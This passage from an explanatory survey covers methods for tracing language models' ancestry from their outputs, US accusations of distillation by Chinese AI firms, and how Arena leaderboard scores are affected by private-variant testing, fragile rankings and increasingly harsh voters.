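Neighbour joining also produces a tree from any table of distances, even if the models' ancestry doesn't form a tree. It puts every model at the tip of a branch, including Mistral 7B, the ancestor of other models in the study. A tree also can't easily represent an R1 distillation, which has two parents because its starting weights come from one model and its training data from another.

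*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *TokenPrint*'s, compared whole answers instead of their first characters. The team gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compressed each model's lists into one short "DNA" vector. The method correctly told documented relatives from random pairs about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for PhyloLM. Random pairs are the easy case, though, and each test set held only about 33 pairs. The method also suggested which Llama models Orca 2 is related to. Microsoft's model card lists Llama as Orca 2's ancestor without giving the version, and Orca 2's vector fell among the chat versions of Llama.

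### One-word answers from 165 models

A much smaller sample of text also shows traces of a model's family. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter for ten things, including a random number, a favourite colour, a random city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times. The whole census took 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

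Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner measured the distance between two models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same frequencies and 1 when they share no answers. Averaged over all the prompts, the distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of two different models.

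To test for family, Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the census, compared with 18.4% by chance. Results varied widely among the larger families:

| Family | Models | Members assigned correctly | Assignments to the family that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 21 | 90% | 70% |
| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
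| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% | 46% |
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% | 54% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini | 11 | 55% | 43% |

When Bruckner grouped all the models at once, the groups barely matched the families. He built a tree, cut it into 19 groups to match the 19 family labels, and compared the two using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The result was 0.023. Bruckner attributes this partly to the label "other", which covers 17 unrelated models, but those are only a tenth of the census and can't explain a value so close to zero by themselves. A model's closest neighbour is often a relative, but the families aren't clearly separated. The method can therefore suggest a possible relative for a given model, but it can't reliably sort a large set of models into families.

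The three models closest to Cogito v2.1 were all DeepSeek models, and its developer had trained it from a DeepSeek base. Palmyra X5, which Writer sells as its own model, was 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen3 model, about the typical distance between two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical anomaly and makes no accusation. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Later training had apparently changed its answers enough to hide its ancestry, so a large distance between two models' fingerprints doesn't rule out shared weights.

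### What battles can't supply

All these methods need many answers to the same prompts under known conditions. PhyloLM takes 4,096 continuations from each model, and Bruckner's census took up to 1,200 main samples. By contrast, Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and each model usually answers a prompt once.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, worked out what that does to a comparison. Suppose that d is the true distance between two models' typical answers, V is how much each model's answers to the same prompt vary, and R is the number of answers per prompt. The squared distance that a researcher measures is then, on average:

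$$\text{measured } d^2 = d^2 + \frac{V_A}{R} + \frac{V_B}{R}$$

With one answer per prompt, the last two terms are largest. A model with varied answers will then seem far from every other model, and even from itself. With 20 answers per prompt, the error is a twentieth as large. A single battle isn't enough to estimate V, because each model answers the prompt only once.

Sampling settings also affect how similar answers look. Lowering the temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens less often, so its answers become more uniform. Hu and colleagues compared 41 models at several temperatures and found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's answers by 3.05 units on average, compared with 2.73 units between two models of the same family and 4.00 between unrelated models. To account for this, they collected reference answers from each model at several settings. They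 could then pick the right model out of 115 about 81% of the time from four answers to each of 20 prompts. Someone reading battle transcripts may not know which settings were used.

Each battle gives two models the same prompt, so researchers can average the similarity of their answers over many battles, as Bakshi and colleagues did. They can use this average to test whether similar pairs get more decisive votes, but it is a poor basis for a family tree of models because each pair answers different prompts. For public models, researchers can solve this problem by sending all of them the same prompts directly. They can't do this for an unreleased model under a code name, because Arena decides which models answer.

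### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

Similarity between models' answers could still be useful if it predicted how the models behave. People increasingly use one model to check another, which helps little if both make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar 38 models were in their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, and how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

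Their measure relies on file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two similar texts compress better together than separately. Say that two answers compress to m and n bytes, where m is the smaller number, and to t bytes when joined together. The distance between them is then:

$$\text{distance}=\frac{t-m}{n}$$

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of every answer and repeated the calculation. They removed whatever the shuffled texts could predict, so the remaining similarity reflected how the answers were ordered and built rather than their length and mix of characters.

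Pairs that were more different on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when stronger language models were used to measure meaning. Difference in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers (−0.019), and it had also predicted decisive votes less well than wording did.

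The effect is large enough to have some practical use. When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models for their diversity and took each group's majority answer, the groups got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally able groups. But they measured diversity from repeated answers to fixed prompts, so similarity in battle transcripts may not predict shared errors equally well.

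Tieman and Markou say that their observations "do not identify a unique mechanism" and that prompts and settings could also produce the patterns they measured, although the term "generative process" in the paper's title suggests a finding about how the models work.

### Similar outside, different inside

*TokenPrint* shows that models can produce similar output without sharing an internal design. Pythia models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier text for each new token, while RWKV is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary forward. Both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The corrected overlap between RWKV's and Pythia's most likely next tokens was 0.43, the same as among the Pythia models themselves, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relation.

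Identical weights can also produce different answers. In Hu and colleagues' temperature experiment, answers from the same weights differed more than those of two related models. A system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator places before the conversation, can also change a model's tone and formatting. Even the markers that a chat service adds around a user's message shifted the continuations enough that Yax and colleagues analyzed chat models separately.

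Light tuning can also have a large effect. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ten mathematics examples, which moved its vector by 0.69. Training on 10,000 examples moved it by 0.80, so ten were enough to produce most of the shift. The training could alter every weight, but ten examples probably changed the weights only slightly. The vector's overall pattern remained recognizable.

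Evidence about models' internals has to come from more direct sources than their answers. The best evidence of common descent is the weights. Researchers can look for parameters that two models share, reconstruct a tree of fine-tuned versions from the weights, or even trace a model to the random numbers it started from. The next best evidence is activations, the values inside a model as it processes a text. A method called REEF compares two models' activations on the same inputs to test whether one derives from the other. Both kinds of test need access to the models' internals, which Arena's visitors don't have and developers of closed models rarely give.

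Token probabilities carry more information than finished text and are easier to get for some models than for others, but they are still output. Wu, Zhao and Chen used them to look for the starting models of five R1 distillations among 33 candidates. The true starting model ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative. As *TokenPrint* concludes, output can narrow the search to a group of closely related models without identifying the exact one.

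Even identical weights would establish only where a model came from. To show that two models solve a problem by the same mechanism, researchers would have to find the parts of each model that produce its answers, change them, and check that the answers change in the same way.

### The distillation accusations

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded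 to requests for comment.

The agencies' evidence is mostly about access. They describe accounts shared by teams of developers, proxies that hide where a request comes from, automatic switching when a provider blocks one route, and prompts designed to draw out a model's reasoning. They advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They also list the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied, but present these as findings without the supporting records.

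One list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with their release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out, so those two could have contributed only to later updates.

Companies' own records support the broader charge. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Chinese laboratories, according to Lawfare. Just Security reported that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Such records can show that someone collected the answers, but not what they did with them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation,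 drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that do show organizations using American models' output for training.

Stylistic likeness could link a student model to its teacher, but finding the model with the nearest style is too crude a test. Z.AI makes the GLM models, and the agencies say that it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. In Bruckner's July census, ten of the twelve GLM models had another GLM model as their nearest neighbour. This doesn't rule out distillation, because models from the same family will usually be closest to each other even if all of them learned from Claude. A student may also pick up a teacher's coding skills without its style, and Modarres and colleagues' classifier almost never confused Minitron 8B with the model it came from.

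A better test would follow one company's models over time. The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, K3 should resemble Fable 5 more than K2 did, and the increase should be larger than for other companies' models over the same period. Researchers would need to repeat the same prompts on fixed versions of the models, with matched settings. A positive result would support the agencies' claim, but K3 could also have become more like Claude by training on Claude-written text from the web. The similarity formulas also give the same number in both directions, so only release dates and records could show which model learned from the other.

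A planted pattern would be stronger evidence of distillation than natural style. The agencies advise providers that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, to make the copied data less useful. A provider could instead add a rare, harmless quirk to those answers, then look for it in the suspect's next model. If the quirk appeared there and in no other company's models, convergence and ordinary shared data would be poor explanations. However, The Next Web points out that a provider that alters answers for the wrong account would be giving an ordinary customer worse answers without telling them.

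## Meta's Llama 4 entry and the testing of private variants

A leaderboard score is useful only if readers know exactly which model earned it. In April 2025, many readers of Arena's leaderboard didn't know which model had earned Meta's score, because Meta had entered an unreleased version of its new model and then used that version's score to advertise the released one.

### The version that came second

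Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena. That placed it second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. Testers soon noticed that the Arena version differed from the downloadable one, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had labelled the Arena version as optimized for conversation.

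People who tried both versions of Maverick noticed that the Arena version wrote much longer answers and used many emojis. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* suggested that Meta had tuned it to please voters with detailed, clearly formatted answers. Several testers also reported that Maverick did much worse on other platforms than on Arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

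Arena responded within days, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the downloadable version and announced that it would change its rules. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimized for chat, as reported in AI News' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. The released Maverick later ranked 32nd, behind older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

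Formatting explains only part of this drop. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control on, which is still far above 32nd. So the chat tuning probably changed something else that voters liked. It may have been the tone, which style control doesn't measure, or the answers may have been more helpful, but it's impossible to tell from the rankings alone.

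The name "Llama 4 Maverick" therefore covered two models with very different scores. Arena has since made some of its labels more exact. According to its changelog, it renamed Grok-4-fast to Grok-4-fast-chat in December 2025 to identify the variant. In August 2026 it changed the scores of an image model, Cosmos3-Super, to reflect the developer's own service instead of another company's.

### How many variants developers tested

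At the end of April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which showed that Maverick's experimental version was one of many variants Meta had tested. The study covers about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They acknowledge they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles.

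Arena's public data leave out battles with private variants, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. This method can be wrong, as the guesses about Hunter Alpha were. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. The Decoder reports seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. Meta's total may be unusually high because it was about to launch Llama 4.

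Singh and colleagues described this as an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). It added that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were not clear about this.

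### Why the best of several scores is too high

Arena publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. If the developer tests several variants and releases the one with the highest score, the published score will be too high on average, even when all the variants are equally good.

Suppose every variant has a true score of 1,300 points, but chance makes each test come out at either 1,290 or 1,310, with equal probability. A developer that tests one variant gets 1,300 on average. One that tests two variants and keeps the higher score gets 1,310 unless both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 1,305. With ten variants, at least one test almost always comes out high, so the average is almost 1,310, even though the model is no better.

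The size of the effect on Arena depends on the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 had a margin of 11 points after 2,906 votes in September 2026. If every variant has a similar margin and the errors are normally distributed, the expected gains are:

| Equally good variants tested | Gain with about 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 7 points | 11 points |
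| 10 | 9 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 11 points | 19 points |
| 50 | 13 points | 22 points |

These figures are close to the platform's own estimate. LMArena ran a simulation based on real votes and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The platform's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation gave the variants different true scores, so the result depends on how much the researchers assumed they would differ. It also argues that choosing a truly better variant is not an error, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

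This objection is correct about the 100 points, because luck can't explain most of them. The platform also argues that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in after the release. It eventually does, but if the early votes still count, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones removes only about half of the bias.

If a developer chooses a variant because voters like it, new votes won't remove its advantage. A chattier variant that people prefer will keep its higher score. LMArena wrote that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". The experimental Maverick was certainly better at winning votes, but that doesn't establish that it was better at mathematics or coding. Selecting variants this way makes the score no worse as a measure of what voters prefer, but weaker as evidence of general ability.

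In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that the platform's first response ignored the selection problem by stressing that it publishes only the released model's score. He wanted a footnote for each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores, to help readers tell a consistently strong group of variants from a single lucky one.

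### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the platform they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

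LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. Nobody was claiming one, since the copies were identical. Each copy's margin was about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation. But the gap was still enough to move a model several places, and a developer that could choose between the two scores would choose the higher one, 1,069.

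The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one to the other. Both had been finalists in Cohere's internal tests, where each did slightly better on different benchmarks. A developer with candidates this close can easily end up choosing which one to release by Arena score.

### Who gets the battles and the prompts

A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise score, and its developer sees more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues measured the share of a day's battles that each model took part in. The highest share for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka. LMArena replied that it gives more battles to the leading models, whoever makes them.

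The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data open models receive. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts these models' share at 8.9% and that of open-weight models such as Llama at 29.7%. The two shares total 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. OpenAI alone received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%.

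A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data. Developers that test private variants receive still more prompts.

These prompts are useful partly because visitors repeat them, so a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month. Cohere received 197,217 single-turn conversations through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Within a month, about 20% of the prompts on average were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts were repeated word for word in January.

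### Training on Arena's data

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which included mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version then answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of difficult questions from Arena's users, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the versions' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

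| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26 percentage points. MMLU scores fell slightly, but the version with the most Arena data scored higher than the one with less, so there is no clear sign that Arena data harmed the model's knowledge.

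LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a static test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source as the test. Bharadwaj, Zhang and their colleagues also found that AI judges react differently from people to features like length and emojis.

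The experiment also didn't compare Arena data with conversations from another site. Arena battles are ordinary conversations, and they replaced data that was partly mathematics and code, so other conversations might have raised the win rate too. The result is good evidence that this kind of data helps a model answer Arena-like prompts. It doesn't show how many points a leading laboratory would gain with human voters, or that any laboratory has trained its models this way.

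### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to a modestly smaller share of proprietary models (80%) than of open-weight (88%) or open-source (89%) ones.

A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, which can distort the scores if visitors start asking different things. In one simulation, four models competed in 2,000 battles on two kinds of task, and the second kind became more common halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the order of all four in the final ranking. The removed model received no votes after the mix of tasks changed, and the others no longer gained or lost points against it.

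Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in this simulation. For example, one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that removing models can change a ranking when their relative strengths differ this much between tasks, but it doesn't show that removals changed Arena's ranking. LMArena accepted part of the criticism and promised to mark retired models clearly.

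### The rules in 2026

LMArena (2025) issued new rules on 27 May 2025 that explicitly allowed developers to test several private variants and promised a public list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, its released model's score would be "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The platform broadened this rule in September 2025 and now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, though the current policy doesn't specify how many.

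The table compares the main requests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the rules in force in October 2026:

| Request | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed limit, as long as the system can handle them |
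| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |

Arena's rules now cover what Meta did with Maverick. Arena lists only models that the public can use, except for early releases that visitors can already try in its direct chat. For these, the developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested that version. A developer can still tune a model to win votes and choose it from dozens of variants, as long as it releases the same model it tested.

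Outsiders would find it hard to detect this selection, because Arena doesn't publish the number of variants behind a score. In its May 2025 policy, Arena committed to sharing all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July of that year, but its April 2026 policy committed to sharing only "a fraction of the data".

### Two votes out of 57,477

Even when everyone follows the rules, first place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined an Arena release of 57,477 votes. GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first and GPT-4-1106-preview second, but removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, reversed their order. Removing three changed which model ranked fifth.

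Trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long, so Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the score gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect and recalculated all the scores. Because they recalculated the scores, the reversals they report are certain, but the method could miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the two models' order.

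GPT-4-1106-preview lost both votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry fit moves a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it, so one careless vote can cancel out many expected wins.

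The same test on other data gave these results:

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
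| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions made the ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, sturdier. But MT-bench compared only six models, and they found that rankings are more fragile when the top scores are close. The basketball result suggests that careless voting isn't the main cause of fragile rankings, since basketball games aren't decided by votes and first place there was still more fragile than on most of the Arena boards.

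These are worst cases. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and a lead of several points is harder to overturn than the one between the two GPT-4 versions. For a model with 10,000 votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength, removing a loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning would raise its score by about 0.06 points. Closing a seven-point gap would take around 110 such removals, or about 34 if the model had 3,000 votes. A newly listed model's seven-point lead can therefore depend on a few dozen surprising votes, about 1% of its total, so it is reasonable to treat the two models as roughly tied.

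Confidence intervals help but don't fully solve the problem. Huang, Shen and colleagues also tested rankings based on intervals and found that, on some boards with one clear leader, removing a small share of the votes was enough to end its sole lead. They also cite a study by Min and colleagues (2025) of adding votes to help a chosen model, which found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

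## Unchanged models judged more harshly over time

Arena calculates its scores from votes cast many months apart, which assumes that voters keep judging by the same standard. Yet people regularly complain that a chatbot has become worse, when the model could have changed or they could have come to expect more of it. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to separate the two by studying votes on models that hadn't changed. Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

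### Following the same pairs

A model can change while its name stays the same. On 27 June 2023, the model that Arena listed as GPT-4 switched automatically from OpenAI's March version to its June version. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the two versions behaved differently on several tasks. For example, accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

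When Arena separated the votes for the two versions, the March version scored 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. But the votes came from different months, so a change in the voters or their prompts might explain the gap instead. Arena therefore brought the March version back, and it was still performing well after 1,000 new votes.

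Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only frozen models, which don't change. Their data came from the public log of 129 models that Bakshi and colleagues also used. They kept 33 models that developers had released as dated versions and 73 with fixed public weights, and excluded 23 whose names could refer to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

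To measure the change within each pair, they fitted this formula:

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

Voters choose "both are bad" more often for two weak models than for two strong ones, so each pair has its own baseline α. The slope β then reflects only how votes on the same two models changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval about 1.4 to 2.1) and averaged 17.1%.

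This rate probably shouldn't be extended over the whole 15 months. In separate estimates for each month, August 2024 was 17.8 points above May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and most pairs of models were on the site together for only a few months. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The longest-running pairs show the change without a fitted formula. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all of them, and the average share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. They included some of the strongest pairs of 2023, such as GPT-4's June version against Claude 2.0, as well as pairs of small open models.

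This rise barely shows in Arena's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the average model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. Better models should have led to fewer "both are bad" votes, but harsher judging cancelled out the effect of the improvement.

### Fewer winners, same favourites

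The additional rejections replaced decisive votes, not ties:

| Outcome | Average | Change per month, 2023–24 | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One model wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

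Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the difference with a simple model. A voter sees answers of quality q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub>, and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter clicks "both are bad" if:

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

A voter rejects both answers if neither meets its threshold, and otherwise chooses the better one. If answer A has a quality of 6 and answer B has a quality of 5, a voter with a threshold of 4 chooses A. Raising the threshold to 7 makes the voter reject both, but no threshold would make it choose B. Reading more closely and finding more faults in both answers has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the votes can't be used to tell which happened.

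The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes still depends on which model would have won the battles that voters now call "both are bad". Suppose 64 of 100 battles have a winner and the stronger model wins 43 of those 64, or 67%. If ten of the 64 become "both are bad", and the stronger model would have won seven of those ten, it wins 36 of the remaining 54, which is still 67%. If the weaker model would have won all ten, the stronger model's share rises to 80%. Chen, Zheng and Zhu expected the share to hold steady because people can compare two answers on a page without a remembered standard.

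The stronger model's share held steady in 2024. With 95% confidence, it moved by no more than 1.9 points in either direction that year, although voters became about 14 points more likely to reject both answers. The evidence from 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and only a small set of early models.

Arena's scores could still change even if the share stayed steady, because Arena counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. In the example where the share stays at 67%, the stronger model's average result, including these half-wins, falls from 61% to 59% as voters reject more answers. The gap implied by those votes shrinks from 78 points to 63.

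### Prompts, servers and the page itself

Keeping the models fixed doesn't keep everything else fixed, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes and with various adjustments:

| Votes or adjustment | Change in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | +1.71 points |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | +1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, single turn | +1.30 |
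| Frequently repeated prompts | +1.61 (not significant) |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | +1.41 |
| Open-weight models | +2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between page changes | +1.03 |
| Last week of data left out | +1.56 |
| Same voter identifier over time | +1.90 |
| Same identifier and same pair | +2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

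The most serious alternative explanation is that prompts became harder, since people may ask more of chatbots as they learn what chatbots can do. The log contains no prompt texts, only labels such as language and seven difficulty tags assigned by a language model. A trick question can be short and simple by these measures, and both models can still get it wrong. Frequently repeated prompts would be a better test, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out that nothing changed, and the mix of those prompts may also have shifted.

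The researchers estimated that the unrecorded features of prompts would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. But this assumes that all features together could explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If they could explain 10%, the unrecorded features would have to be only 2.7 times as important. That seems quite possible, since whether two models both fail depends heavily on the exact question.

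A frozen model can also give different answers if the company running it changes the instructions or settings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for signs of this in answer length. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their test for stable length. Llama 3 70B's weights were fixed, but its answers grew by 5.9% a month, after allowing for the opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Either its settings or the kinds of questions must have changed. The rise in rejections was smaller among the eight stable models, but still clear.

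More recent monitoring also suggests that supposedly fixed models can change. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over several months they detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Outsiders usually have to trust that a service is running the model it lists. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of nine model providers published enough information for outsiders to verify that the version in use was the one the provider had evaluated.

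Changes to Arena's page don't seem to explain the trend. The page's code changed 56 times during the study, and rejections still rose between the changes. Rejections shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, around the eleven largest changes, and by the same amount around dates when nothing major had changed.

But some of the rise was sudden, which gradually rising standards don't explain well. Rejections of the same pairs jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points in the last week of the data, when daily traffic rose from about 5,800 battles to 7,500. New models may have attracted different users or different questions.

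### The same voters and new ones

Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month each and found that rejections rose within the same identifier, so sceptics replacing early enthusiasts can't fully explain the rise. Rejections also rose when the same identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later, though this comparison used only 11,642 votes. Someone casting a first recorded vote in August 2024 was also 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than someone doing so in May 2023.

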